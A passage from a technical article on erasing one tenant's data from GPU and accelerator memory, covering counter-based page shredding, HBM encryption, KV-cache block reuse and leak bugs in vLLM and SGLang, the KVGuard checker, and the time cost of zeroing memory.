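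The hardware must never use the same counter value twice for the same address and key. As Yang and Jog explain in *LÆGIS*, a 2026 paper on the speed of confidential computing on GPUs, if two messages share a pad, then C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, so the ciphertexts reveal how the plaintexts differ. A device that kept its key but restarted its counters for each tenant would reuse pads. A new tenant who obtained both ciphertexts could then use her own data to work out the previous tenant's. The device should therefore replace the key whenever it restarts the counters.

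### Silent Shredder

*Silent Shredder* (Awad, Manadhata and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known design that clears pages by changing counters. It is for non-volatile main memory, which keeps its contents without power. One type, phase-change memory, writes slowly, and its cells wear out after about 100 million writes each, so zeroing pages takes time and shortens the memory's life. In the graph-analysis programs the team tested, zeroing accounted for about 42% of memory writes. Non-volatile memory already needs encryption, because a thief could remove and read it, and the design reuses the encryption's counters.

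Each 4 KB page has a 64-bit major counter, and each of its 64 cache lines has a 7-bit minor counter. Both go into the calculation of the pad. Awad and colleagues considered giving every process its own key but rejected this as impractical. The memory controller would have to know which process it was serving, and processes that share data would need the same key. They also considered increasing all the minor counters. These are so short that they would overflow more often, and each overflow forces the controller to re-encrypt the page. The final design works as follows:

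1. The operating system sends the memory controller a "shred" command for a page instead of writing zeros to it.
2. The controller tells the caches to discard their copies of the page.
3. It adds one to the major counter and sets all the minor counters to zero.
4. When the caches confirm that they have discarded their copies, the controller reports that the page is ready.
5. If the new owner reads a line whose minor counter is zero, the controller returns zeros without reading the memory.
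6. Once the new owner has written to a line, its minor counter is no longer zero and reads work normally.

The minor counters record which 64-byte lines the current owner has written, so the controller can restrict the owner to reading only those lines.

The team tested the design on a simulated eight-core computer with 16 GB of non-volatile memory. They ran 26 mixes of standard benchmark programs and three graph programs, and compared the results with a system that wrote zeros straight to memory. Silent Shredder eliminated 48.6% of writes on average. Memory reads were 3.3 times faster, partly because about half the read traffic no longer had to go to the memory. The processor completed 6.4% more instructions per clock cycle, and 19.3% more on the workloads that zeroed the most pages.

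An accelerator would probably gain less. The simulation covered the phases in which programs start up and build their data, when they allocate a lot of new memory, and it assumed that writes took twice as long as reads. A language-model server allocates most of its HBM once and keeps it for as long as it runs, and DRAM does not have the same problem with slow writes and wear.

The scheme also has a security weakness, because the old ciphertext stays in memory until the new owner writes over it, the key survives, and the old major counter is just one less than the current one. An attacker who could restore the old counters could make the controller decrypt the old page. Awad and colleagues therefore require protection against tampering with the counters or replaying old ones. Two members of the team, Haber and Manadhata, later acknowledged in *Improved Security for Non-Volatile Main Memory*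 that replacing zeroing with encryption can sometimes be less secure. They proposed updating the major counter with a pseudorandom function, which presumably makes the old value harder to work out.

### Which accelerators encrypt their memory

The H100 has no memory key to destroy. According to Yang and Jog, even in confidential mode the GPU decrypts pages when they arrive and stores them in HBM as plaintext. Deleting the session keys therefore leaves the contents of HBM as readable as before.

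NVIDIA's designers left HBM unencrypted because they regard the chip's package as a sufficient barrier against probing. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 designs for trusted execution environments on accelerators, accepts this reasoning and rates the physical threat to unencrypted HBM as minimal, but the threat to separate memory chips on the circuit board as much more serious. This is sensible for physical attacks, but it doesn't address leftover data, which the next tenant can read without opening the package.

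NVIDIA seems to follow the same logic in its newer products. NVIDIA (2025) states in its confidential-computing release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external video memory. The entry for the B200, a data-centre GPU with HBM, contains no such statement.

Even for the RTX PRO 6000, the notes don't give the number of memory keys or explain when the GPU replaces them. In this mode each GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time, so a single key would separate successive tenants if the GPU destroyed it at every reset, but customers can't assume that it does.

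It is less clear whether the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts its HBM. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", but protecting memory doesn't have to involve encryption. The NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists access checks, control of paging and address translation alongside memory encryption as ways for a host to protect data in use. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus, but that may not include the connection between a GPU and its own HBM. A customer who wants to rely on cryptographic erasure would need NVIDIA to confirm that HBM holds ciphertext, and to explain how many keys there are and what destroys them.

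Wang and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about other makers. They group the H100 with several research designs that leave on-package memory unencrypted, including one for an AMD GPU and one for Graphcore's AI processor. These designs don't show whether the two companies' current products encrypt that memory.

### What it would cost to encrypt HBM

Zeroing takes time only when memory passes from one tenant to another, but encryption adds work to every memory access. In conventional designs, much of that overhead comes from metadata. For each 64-byte block of data, the hardware stores an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication code that reveals tampering. Together these add 25% to the memory required. Yang and Jog report that Intel's SGX sets aside the same share on CPUs. On an 80 GB GPU, 25% would be 20 GB.

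The metadata also slows large reads. A CPU usually reads one 64-byte block at a time and needs one set of metadata for it. An accelerator reads kilobytes or megabytes at once, so a design made for CPUs has to fetch many sets of metadata for a single read.

Wang and colleagues count 11 designs that adapt encryption to accelerators, mostly by making each piece of metadata cover more data. GPU programs write much of their data once and then only read it, so neighbouring blocks often have the same counter value. CommonCounters, a GPU design from 2021, therefore uses one 32-bit counter for a whole segment of, for example, 128 KB, which would otherwise need 1,024 counters, one for each 128-byte block. This should work well for model weights but less well for a KV cache, which changes with every new token.

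Silent Shredder's counters are also fairly compact, at 64 bytes for each 4 KB page. That is about 1.6%, which would be 1.25 GB on an 80 GB GPU.

Wang and colleagues also simulated an accelerator running language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, assuming 40 clock cycles for each encryption or authentication step. They report an overhead of 48% to 73% before the first token and 40% to 45% while the model generated the rest, which would rule out encryption for most operators. The overhead comes from coordinating two encryption systems. The CPU and the accelerator protect memory in blocks of different sizes, so they have to exchange metadata and re-encrypt data that moves between them. The figures therefore don't isolate the overhead of encrypting HBM.

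A system that needed encryption only for erasure could be much simpler. It could omit the authentication codes, because it would only have to stop the next tenant from reading old data, not detect tampering. It might not need counters either. Yang and Jog note that Intel's TDX, which protects virtual machines on CPUs, encrypts memory with AES-XTS, which has no counters. Deleting the key would work just as well there. The accelerator would still need AES engines fast enough to keep up with HBM, and reads would take slightly longer. Only measurements on real HBM could show how much performance would drop.

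Some current research relies instead on unencrypted HBM. Yang and Jog's design speeds up encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU memory by storing the values needed to compute the pads in HBM, which they assume is safe without encryption. In simulations with the default prefetching settings, programs that rely on such transfers ran 2.2 times as fast on average as under existing confidential computing, and up to 3.1 times as fast. These results don't measure the effect of encrypting HBM, but they show that trusting plaintext HBM has performance benefits, which gives manufacturers a reason not to encrypt it just to make erasure faster.

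### What deleting a key doesn't erase

Memory encryption protects data only after it leaves the chip for DRAM. Caches, registers and local memory hold plaintext because the compute cores need it. Deleting a key would not have prevented the LeftoverLocals attack or the register leaks that Pustelnik and colleagues found, so the device would still have to clear this on-chip memory another way.

Caches can also undo the erasure. A cache may hold data that it has not yet written to HBM. If the device switches keys before the cache writes that data out, the memory controller will encrypt the old tenant's data under the new tenant's key, and the new tenant will be able to read it. The order condition therefore applies to keys as well as pages, and the device has to stop the old tenant's work and empty the caches before it changes the key.

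The system has to overwrite every copy of the key, including any in the AES engine, a security processor's memory or state saved to restart a job. Finding them all should be easier than clearing 80 GB, but one surviving copy could expose everything the tenant left in HBM, whereas a driver that misses a page while zeroing exposes only that page.

What the new tenant sees depends on the design. This table follows from how each one works:

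| Design | What a new tenant reads before writing anything |
|---|---|
| Ordinary zeroing | Zeros |
| New key, without authentication codes | Noise |
| New key, with authentication codes | Probably an error, because the old codes no longer match |
| Silent Shredder | Zeros |
| One key for the whole device, still in use | The previous tenant's data |

Deleting the key turns the old data into noise, which protects the previous tenant but can break the new tenant's programs. Noise would have crashed AMD's RCCL library, for example, just as leftover data did. The system could write zeros to each page before the new tenant first uses it, but deleting the key was supposed to avoid that overwriting. The system could at least spread the work out, because the old data is already unreadable. Silent Shredder avoids the problem but has to keep counters for every page.

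The last row of the table is the most important limit. The memory controller decrypts data for any program whose page tables allow the access. If a driver reassigns a page without clearing it or changing the key, the new tenant can read the old data in plaintext. A single key for the whole device therefore doesn't protect simultaneous tenants from each other, and deleting that key would destroy all their data.

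Tenants who share a device each need their own key, and the controller has to know which key to use for every request. Awad and colleagues thought this impractical for processes. It is easier for virtual machines, and CPUs already support it. A key for each MIG partition also looks feasible because every partition has dedicated memory. An operator could then delete a partition's key before giving its memory to another customer. This would not separate users who share one serving process, because the hardware would encrypt all their data under the same key.

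## The case for clearing inside the application

When one serving process handles conversations from several users, neither the driver nor an encryption key separates those users. Only the serving program records where one conversation ends and the next begins, so supporters of this approach want that program to clear the memory.

The driver misses these handovers because AI software seldom returns memory to it. Requests to the driver are slow, so frameworks make few of them and request a lot of memory each time. When a program discards an array in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, PyTorch's caching allocator normally keeps the memory and reuses it for a later array that fits. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting model weights, describes how PyTorch and vLLM both reserve large contiguous regions of GPU memory to run faster.

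### How a block passes from one conversation to another

vLLM divides its KV-cache buffer into blocks. Each typically has room for 16 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, according to Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*. A server often has hundreds of thousands of free blocks, by vLLM's own account. For each block, the server counts the requests that are using it. Once a block is full, the server also gives it a hash that identifies its tokens and all the tokens before them.

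vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design document, works through an example with ten blocks of four tokens each, numbered from 0. Block 3 changes hands as follows:

1. Request 0 arrives with 15 tokens and takes blocks 0 to 3. The model writes keys and values for each token. The next token fills block 3, and the server records the block's hash.
2. Request 0 ends. The server puts block 3 in a queue of free blocks but leaves its contents and hash in place, so that a later request with the same opening text can reuse them.
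3. Request 2 arrives with 29 tokens, of which the first 12 match request 0's. It reuses blocks 0 to 2 and needs five more. The server takes these from the head of the queue, and the last of them is block 3.
4. The server deletes block 3's hash, so that no other request can match it, and assigns the block to request 2. It does not overwrite the contents.

Request 2's first 28 tokens fill seven blocks, so only its last token goes into block 3. The other three slots in that block still hold keys and values from request 0, which stay there until request 2 generates enough text to overwrite them.

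The server deliberately keeps old contents so that it doesn't have to compute the same keys and values again. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that a popular opening, such as the instructions an operator puts before every conversation, can stay cached indefinitely. By default, one tenant's request can match blocks left by another's. An operator can prevent this with a salt, an extra value included in the hash, so that only requests with the same salt match. The salt restricts this deliberate reuse but doesn't clear the contents of blocks that the server reassigns.

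### When the old contents are harmless

Leftover keys and values normally do no damage. A chatbot's users send text and cannot run their own kernels, so they cannot read the server's memory directly. The kernel that computes attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, should use only as many slots as the request has tokens, and the server fills each of those slots before the kernel reads it. In effect, each request can read only what it has written or what the server shares with it. This design is allowed under the object reuse rule, but its safety here depends entirely on the serving program's bookkeeping.

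Some attention kernels also read the unused slots and multiply their contents by zero. This cancels any ordinary number but not NaN ("not a number"), the special value for an undefined result, because 0 × NaN is still NaN. *Zero freed SSM cache blocks on GPU* (vadiklyutiy, 2026) traces a gradual loss of accuracy in vLLM to this problem. It affected models that combine attention with Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of a key and value for each token. Both kinds of layer take blocks from one pool but store numbers in different formats, so an attention layer could read the bits left by a Mamba layer as NaN. The error then spread to every request that shared the block.

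The first version of the fix zeroed blocks when a request released them. A reviewer pointed out that this would destroy cached text that later requests were meant to reuse. Another reviewer thought that zeroing on release could run in the wrong order, because vLLM schedules work asynchronously. The version that vLLM adopted in March 2026 instead zeroes blocks on allocation and skips those that a request is reusing on purpose. On the GPU that vadiklyutiy tested, the zeroing took about 1% of the time of a step processing new prompts.

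That fix was made for accuracy, and it left two privacy gaps. Old data stays in blocks in the free queue until they are needed again, and the zeroing runs only for models with Mamba layers. For other models, the server kept adding to its list of blocks to clear but never cleared the blocks or emptied the list. The growing list slowly used up the host's memory until a developer noticed in June 2026.

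One person reported in April 2026 that ordinary models leak too. According to VulDB's *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, a submission to a vulnerability database, one user's conversation could influence another's answer or even "appear verbatim" in it, and the fault occurred in all ten runs. In *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models*, AjAnubolu proposed extending the zeroing to these models, but the change was still open in June.

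The evidence for this leak is weak. GCVE (2026), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, lists the claim as disputed and adds that the proposed patch did not fix the problem. It also quotes a more ordinary explanation, that vLLM processes requests in groups whose size depends on when they arrive, and different groupings can produce different rounding errors and so different answers. The patch is presumably AjAnubolu's, which cites the same bug report. If the answers still differed after the server zeroed the blocks, leftover data probably wasn't the cause.

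### KVGuard's collection of serving bugs

Cheong, Kim and colleagues provide much better evidence in *KVGUARD* (November 2026). They collected 29 bugs in KV-cache block management from the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, and then built a checker, KVGuard, to detect them.

Ordinary debugging tools work at the driver level, so they miss these bugs. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer treats the whole KV cache as one allocation, so a request that reads another user's block is reading a valid address. The tool also counts a block as initialized once any request has written to it.

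KVGuard keeps its own record for each block. One part lists the requests that may read or write the block, and the other marks the slots that requests have written since the server last assigned it. The second part goes back to empty at every new assignment. KVGuard uses the record for five checks:

- Each time the server allocates, shares or frees a block, the operation must fit the block's current owners.
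- The server's table of each request's blocks may list only blocks that the request is allowed to use.
- The copy of that table on the GPU must match the original.
- When a kernel looks up a block, it must stay within its own request's part of the table.
- When a kernel reads or writes a slot, the request must have permission, and a slot that it reads must already contain data from the block's current use.

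The team tested KVGuard on each old bug, using both the version of the software that contained it and the repaired version. KVGuard flagged every faulty version and no repaired one. It also found eight new violations, three in vLLM and five in SGLang, and raised no false alarms.

The table groups the bugs by the labels Cheong and colleagues gave them. The last column is inferred from what each label means.

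| Type of bug | Old | New | Would zeroing blocks have protected the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read of slots that nobody had written since the last assignment | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Use of a block after the server freed it | 5 | 2 | Seldom, because the next owner's data may already be there |
| Wrong or outdated entry in a block table | 9 | 2 | Only if the entry leads to an unused block |
| Access without permission | 3 | 1 | No |
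| Access beyond a table or a block | 3 | 0 | Only if it reaches unused memory |
| Block freed twice | 1 | 0 | No |
| Other allocation errors | 0 | 2 | No |

One of the nine outdated entries also caused a read of unwritten slots, so leftover data was directly involved in 9 of the 29 old bugs and 1 of the 8 new ones. In one of these bugs, vLLM had moved a conversation's blocks to host memory to save space and later needed two of them back. It loaded only one but marked both as ready, and computed the answer using whatever the other block already contained. It might then have shared that block with later requests that began with the same text.

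Most of the other bugs involve data that is still in use. In one SGLang bug, the server freed a block that its prefix cache still listed. A second request wrote its keys and values to that block, and a third request that matched the old prefix then read them. Zeroing the block when the server freed it would not have prevented this. A bug in vLLM let unused rows in a batch access blocks that belonged to active requests. KVGuard counted 276 such accesses per run, and 30 of 64 answers changed.

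Most of the old bugs caused no visible symptom when Cheong and colleagues replayed them, which makes the bugs hard to find and their danger to users hard to judge. The team demonstrated forbidden accesses and altered answers, but not an attacker reading someone else's conversation. To do that, an attacker would have to trigger the bug at the right moment and then get the model to include the other user's data in its answer.

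With a 14-billion-parameter model, KVGuard increased the average time per generated token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Small models slowed down far more because the checks took about as long as the computation. A 1-billion-parameter model took up to 3.7 times as long per token on vLLM with ordinary prompts, and up to 10.8 times as long on SGLang with long ones. The records were at most 0.11% of the size of the KV cache.

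Cheong and colleagues intend KVGuard for testing software before release or checking a small sample of live traffic. It doesn't erase anything, but a server that ran it all the time and stopped at the first violation would enforce the rule that a request can read only what it has written or is allowed to share. For a large model, that might be a reasonable alternative to zeroing, and it would also catch the bugs that zeroing can't prevent.

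### Prompts left in host memory

Clearing the KV cache completely would still leave the text of the conversation elsewhere. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* recovered planted strings from a server's host memory even though a GPU was doing part of the model's computation. The strings were there because ordinary software on the CPU parses the request, inserts the text into a template, and converts it into tokens before the GPU does any work on it.

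After a single request, the researchers found 13 or 14 copies of the prompt, which they traced with a debugger. When a piece of text outgrows its buffer, the program moves it to a larger one and frees the old one with the text still inside. Parsing and templating create more short-lived copies. The memory allocator keeps the freed buffers for reuse without clearing them.

They then ran twelve simulated tenants through one server in turn, first with the ordinary software and then with a version that cleared the KV cache and selected request buffers:

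| | Ordinary server | Server with clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Copies recovered | 110 | 78 |
| Volume of plaintext | 10.8 MB | 3.4 MB |
| Tenants with recoverable prompts | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Clearing removed about 29% of the copies and 69% of the volume, but it didn't fully protect any additional tenants. One surviving copy of a prompt exposes as much as ten, so only the last row matters for a deterministic guarantee.

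Zeroing the KV cache had little effect on speed. The researchers timed 50 requests on each of four models with and without zeroing, and the average response time changed by less than 0.6%. It fell slightly for one model, which suggests that the effect was too small to separate from ordinary variation. These timings cover only the KV cache, which is easy to clear because the server already has a record of where it is. They don't include finding and clearing all the other copies.

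The same researchers also found prompts that clearing memory would not remove. LM Studio, a desktop program for running language models, wrote prompts to a plain-text log by default, where they remained days later. llama.cpp, another serving program, can save a conversation's state and restore it later. It checked that a client had a valid key but not that the conversation belonged to that client. One client restored another's conversation in all 200 trials, and the model then repeated a secret planted in it in 126 of them. Both programs were designed to keep this data, and the remedies are a different log setting and an ownership check.

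### Erasing only the sensitive pages

If only some of the data is sensitive, a system could save time by clearing only that part. In *EraseMe*, Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani (2019) designed a way to automatically choose which pages to clear. They believed that clearing all of a GPU's memory took many seconds. They rejected having each application erase its own secrets, because that would mean rewriting many existing programs and trusting their developers to get it right.

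EraseMe adds circuits to the GPU's memory that sample the bytes in each page and count how often different ranges of values occur. Software then applies the user's rules and marks the pages that look valuable. The operating system clears the marked pages before another program gets them. The user decides what counts as sensitive, but the scheme still needs new memory hardware and a trustworthy operating system.

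The rule that the team tested was based on entropy, a measure of how varied the data is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the page's bytes that fall into range i. An all-white page has an entropy of zero, while a page containing parts of letters has a higher entropy.

A document viewer displayed text reports using an AMD graphics card, and the attacker ran character-recognition software on the image left in memory. The team scored the recovered text against the original, with 100 meaning identical. The score was about 80 when nothing had been erased and below 10 when the 20% of memory pages with the highest entropy had been erased. With 40% erased, the team considered 99% of the information unrecognizable.

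This is a large improvement, but a low score does not guarantee that the data is safe. It measures how well one recognition program did with one kind of document, and a better program might recover more from the 80% of pages that EraseMe did not erase. The score also compares whole texts, so an attacker who recovered only one account number from a long report would score close to zero, even though that number might be all she wanted.

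Entropy is also a poor guide to some of the most sensitive data. A 4,096-byte page might contain only a 32-byte encryption key, with zeros everywhere else. With 16 ranges of values, as in EraseMe's design, the highest possible entropy is 4 bits. If the key's bytes are spread evenly across the ranges, this page scores about 0.09, so it would be among the last that the system erased. Nearly every page of model weights, by contrast, is likely to have high entropy, so a rule that selected them all for erasure would save little time.

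### What an application can still miss

Application developers have an advantage over EraseMe because they don't have to guess from statistics which buffers hold prompts. But even they can misjudge what a buffer contains. In *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a study of reusing KV caches for text in the middle of a prompt, researchers computed a cache for a passage that followed a person's family name and kept only the passage's portion. When a model later used that portion to answer questions, it sometimes produced the name. Each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so a developer who labelled the passage as harmless would have been wrong. The researchers now leave personal text out when they create reusable caches.

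Optimizing compilers create a less obvious problem because they remove work that cannot affect a program's results. If a function fills a buffer with zeros and immediately frees it, no later instruction reads those zeros, so the compiler may delete the write. Someone reviewing the source code would still see the write and notice nothing wrong. C libraries offer functions, such as `explicit_bzero`, that the compiler has to leave in place, but they clear only the buffer the programmer names, so the older copies of a growing piece of text would survive.

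The same thing can happen inside a GPU kernel. A programmer who wanted to guard against LeftoverLocals might zero local memory at the end of each kernel, but the compiler could remove those writes because nothing in the kernel reads the zeros. Zeroing a KV-cache block in HBM is safer because later kernels can read HBM, so the compiler must keep the writes.

Serving programs also copy KV-cache blocks out of the GPU, either to the host's memory to save space or to another machine to divide the work. Zeroing the original block doesn't clear these copies. Clearing a block too early is also dangerous. One of the new bugs Cheong and colleagues found was in SGLang's handling of cancelled requests. The server freed a request's blocks while another machine was still copying them, and if it had zeroed them at that point, the other machine could have received a mixture of real data and zeros.

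Clearing inside the application also works only while the application is running. If the server crashes or an operator kills it, its users' conversations remain in memory, and the driver or a reset has to clear them.

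## What zeroing costs in time and bandwidth

Whether the driver, the hardware or the application does the clearing, the device has to write to every byte it clears. This sets a lower bound on the time:

time ≥ bytes to clear ÷ write bandwidth

Zeroing takes at least as long as the memory's size divided by its write bandwidth, the number of bytes it can accept per second. The actual time is longer because the system must also find the pages, queue the command and confirm that it has finished. If a tenant wants proof of the erasure, that takes more time.

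### Worked examples

NVIDIA lists 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s for the SXM version of the H100, which mounts directly on a server board, so overwriting all of its memory takes at least 24 milliseconds. The PCI Express version has a bandwidth of 2 TB/s and would need at least 40 milliseconds.

Newer accelerators have more memory but don't take longer to clear. NVIDIA lists 288 GB of memory at 19.2 TB/s for the Rubin GPU, which gives a minimum clearing time of 15 milliseconds. Rubin has 3.6 times the H100's memory and 5.7 times its bandwidth. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack can clear their memories simultaneously, so the minimum for the whole rack is about the same as for one GPU.

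A single block of a language model's KV cache is far smaller. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values for every token. Each key or value consists of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. A block for 16 tokens then holds

16 × 80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 5,242,880 bytes

or 5 MiB.

| Memory to clear | Bandwidth | Least possible time |
|---|---|---|
| One 5 MiB KV-cache block on an H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 1.6 microseconds |
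| A 1 GiB buffer on an H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 0.32 milliseconds |
| All 80 GB of an H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 24 milliseconds |
| All 288 GB of a Rubin GPU | 19.2 TB/s | 15 milliseconds |

These are peak bandwidths, and writing can be slower than reading. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both speeds for NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU with two chips in one package. A program running on one chip read ordinary memory at 5,230 GB/s but wrote to it at 3,795 GB/s. If an H100's writes fell short of its listed bandwidth by the same proportion, clearing all its memory would take 33 milliseconds instead of 24.

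Both times are short compared with how long a tenant keeps the memory. An operator who cleared all 80 GB once a minute would use 24 milliseconds out of every 60 seconds, or 0.04% of the bandwidth. Clearing it both on free and on allocation would use 0.08%. Clearing it once every second would use 2.4%.

A model writes each token's keys and values to the KV cache once and reads them again for every later token. If a conversation continues for 500 tokens after a cache block fills up, zeroing that block adds one write to about 500 reads.

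### Fixed overhead and contention

For most workloads, bandwidth use accounts for a small part of zeroing's performance impact. Most of the impact comes from the fixed overhead of each operation, the time programs spend waiting, and the slowdown of other work that needs the memory at the same time.

In the Blackwell measurements, one thread on one GPU took 123 microseconds to reserve, map and release 2 MiB of ordinary memory, and 148 microseconds for 64 MiB. Thirty-two times as much memory took only a fifth longer, which suggests that most of the time is fixed overhead. If a serving program returned each 5 MiB KV block to the driver, the request would take far longer than the 1.6 microseconds of writing zeros.

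The overhead is much smaller if the serving program clears the block itself, and smaller still if it clears many blocks with a single kernel launch. This probably explains why zeroing the KV cache changed average response times by less than 0.6% in the experiments on local servers.

An older experiment on local memory also points to fixed overhead. Di Pietro and colleagues timed a kernel that added two lists of numbers, with and without a step that overwrote local memory. They overwrote it with a value from the input instead of a zero so that compiler optimization wouldn't distort the result. The step added an average of 1.66 milliseconds on the GeForce GT 640 and 0.27 milliseconds on the Tesla C2050, regardless of how many locations the kernel accessed. If the GeForce had spent the whole 1.66 milliseconds writing to its 32 KB of local memory, its write speed would have been about 20 MB/s,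 which is implausibly slow for on-chip memory.

How much zeroing slows other work depends on what else is running. A model that reads 40 GB of weights to generate each token needs at least 12 milliseconds per token on an H100. If the driver clears a 1 GiB buffer at full speed during that time, the token arrives about 0.3 milliseconds late, or less than 3%. If it clears 40 GB, the token takes twice as long.

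Two programs running together can also slow each other down more than their separate speeds would suggest. On Blackwell, Wang and colleagues ran two halves of a matrix calculation on the GPU's two chips and placed each half's data on the other chip. Run alone, each half was less than 4% slower than with its data on the same chip. When both ran together, each took about 37 microseconds instead of 21. They suspect contention on the path between the chips but could not confirm it directly. The test did not include zeroing, but background clearing uses the same kind of shared path, so an operator should measure its effect while real jobs are running.

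### The 20-second figure

The belief that zeroing is prohibitively slow rests partly on an unreliable figure, which Fang and colleagues used to argue for EraseMe, their system for clearing only the sensitive pages. Their introduction cites *CUDA Leaks* for the claim that zeroing 512 MB of GPU memory takes around 20 seconds, but a table on the next page gives 20 seconds for 2 GB on the GeForce GT 640. They then write that clearing a GPU's entire global memory takes 20 to 80 seconds, depending on the machine.

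In the original experiment, Di Pietro and colleagues used CUDA's fill function to zero buffers from 16 MB to 512 MB, in steps of 16 MB. The time rose linearly with buffer size, as expected from the lower bound. It rose more steeply on the GeForce than on the Tesla, which they attributed to the GeForce having 2 multiprocessors and the Tesla 14. The Tesla also had much faster memory, which probably mattered at least as much for large buffers.

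The 20-second figure does not appear in the text of the 2013 version. That version describes the overhead for global memory as "not negligible" and, a few lines later, as "very small" in absolute terms. It supports the second description with values of 1.66 and 0.27 milliseconds, but these are the same as in the local-memory test, so it isn't clear which experiment they belong to. Fang and colleagues cite the 2016 journal version, which may be where the 20-second figure was added.

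The 20-second figure is far too large, wherever it came from. The usual version of the GT 640 had a memory bandwidth of about 28.5 GB/s, enough to overwrite 2 GB in 0.07 seconds. Taking 20 seconds to clear 2 GB would mean running at less than a 280th of that speed, and taking 20 seconds to clear 512 MB would mean less than a thousandth. The two versions of the figure also contradict each other. Clearing time is proportional to memory size, so a card that needed 20 seconds for 512 MB would need 80 seconds for 2 GB.

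A unit error is the most likely explanation. At 28.5 GB/s, filling 512 MB takes about 18 milliseconds, so a result of 20 milliseconds would be believable, and Di Pietro and colleagues did their timing in milliseconds. This is a guess, but an efficient fill would not need 20 seconds at that bandwidth. EraseMe's case for clearing only a fifth of the pages is much weaker if clearing all of them takes a few hundredths of a second.

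### Allocation and release on Blackwell and the MI300A

If a driver makes a program wait for clearing, the wait should appear in the time the program spends allocating or freeing memory. But those operations include other work, so a slow allocation doesn't show that clearing is slow. Two recent studies report allocation or freeing times for data-centre hardware, and neither attributes them to clearing.

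On the B300, Wang and colleagues measured a median cycle of 877.7 microseconds for 1 GiB of ordinary memory, including 194.0 microseconds to create the allocation and 475.4 to release it. At the write speed they measured from one chip, zeroing 1 GiB would take about 283 microseconds, so the release was long enough to contain a complete wipe. However, they break the time down only by function call and don't say how much of any call is spent clearing memory.

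The team mainly studied localized memory, NVIDIA's term for memory that a program requests on one particular chip. With localized memory, the same 1 GiB cycle took 11,543 microseconds, thirteen times as long. The team traced the extra time to NVIDIA's driver, which updated a mapping table in steps of 2 MiB and synchronized the whole GPU after each one. This synchronization and the discarding of cached address translations took up between 77% and 87% of the time of each mapping call. Combining the steps and synchronizing once made creation seven times as fast on a related GPU, the B200. Someone who knew only the total time might easily have blamed zeroing for the delay.

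In the B200 tests, creating an ordinary 256 MiB allocation took 10.3 microseconds. Zeroing that much memory in that time would require writing at 26 TB/s, more than even the newer Rubin's listed bandwidth, so the driver can't have cleared the whole buffer while the program waited. It may have cleared the pages earlier or not at all, and the timing doesn't show which. A 512 MiB allocation took 119.1 microseconds, and the team doesn't explain the jump.

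AMD's MI300A, the chip in the El Capitan supercomputer, combines a CPU and a GPU that share 128 GiB of HBM. In *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*, Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues (2025) timed the chip's memory allocation functions by allocating 100 buffers and then freeing them. The standard GPU function took 10 microseconds for anything up to 16 KiB and 37 milliseconds for 1 GiB. Freeing was faster than allocating for small buffers but slower from 2 MiB upward, taking up to 22 times as long at 256 MiB.

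A GPU program on the same device reached about 3.5 TB/s, at which rate 1 GiB takes 0.3 milliseconds. The allocation took roughly 120 times as long, so HBM bandwidth cannot have been the limit. Wahlgren and colleagues attribute the differences between allocation functions to when the system assigns physical pages, and they don't single out clearing. The slow frees could come from a driver that wipes buffers on release while the program waits, or from one that is slow to remove mappings.

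They also measured an ordinary CPU allocation of 1 GiB, which took only 6 microseconds because the system assigned no physical memory until the program touched each page. When the GPU touched new pages first, the system could supply about 1.1 million of them per second, so a program that used the whole 1 GiB in 4 KiB pages would wait about a quarter of a second in total. A benchmark that stops before the program uses the memory leaves out this delay.

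### UMLoad's breakdown of clearing time

*UMLoad* (Wang, Yang and Chen, 2026) measures clearing separately. The paper presents a system for loading AI models quickly on laptops and small devices whose CPU and GPU share ordinary DRAM. On these devices, GPU memory comes from the operating system's general supply, which the operating system zeroes to prevent leaks between processes. The CPU normally does the zeroing while the program waits.

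In measurements on three devices, zeroing by the CPU took between 41% and 96% of the time needed to allocate 1 GiB of GPU memory. On an Intel laptop chip, clearing 6 GB for a KV cache took 0.63 seconds because the CPU used less than a third of the available memory bandwidth. The GPUs could zero memory 2.5 to 6.4 times as fast as the CPUs.

UMLoad therefore gives the work to the GPU, but that alone left much of the delay, because for each request the CPU still had to find free pages, map them for the GPU, prepare the command and clean up afterwards. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a 4 GiB request took 59.76 milliseconds this way, and the CPU's work accounted for 34.1 milliseconds of that.

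The team then made two changes:

1. They split the request into batches of 64 MiB, so that the CPU could prepare one batch while the GPU zeroed another. The time fell to 29.64 milliseconds. The GPU still sometimes had to wait, because the CPU needed 28.8 milliseconds to submit all the batches and the GPU only 25.6 to zero them.
2. They prepared the GPU's address mappings in advance and reused them, which reduced the mapping work from 10.73 milliseconds to 1.17. The total fell to 25.96.

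The fall from 59.76 to 29.64 milliseconds comes from overlapping the work of the CPU and GPU. It is not the gain from replacing the CPU with the GPU, since the GPU did the zeroing in both cases.

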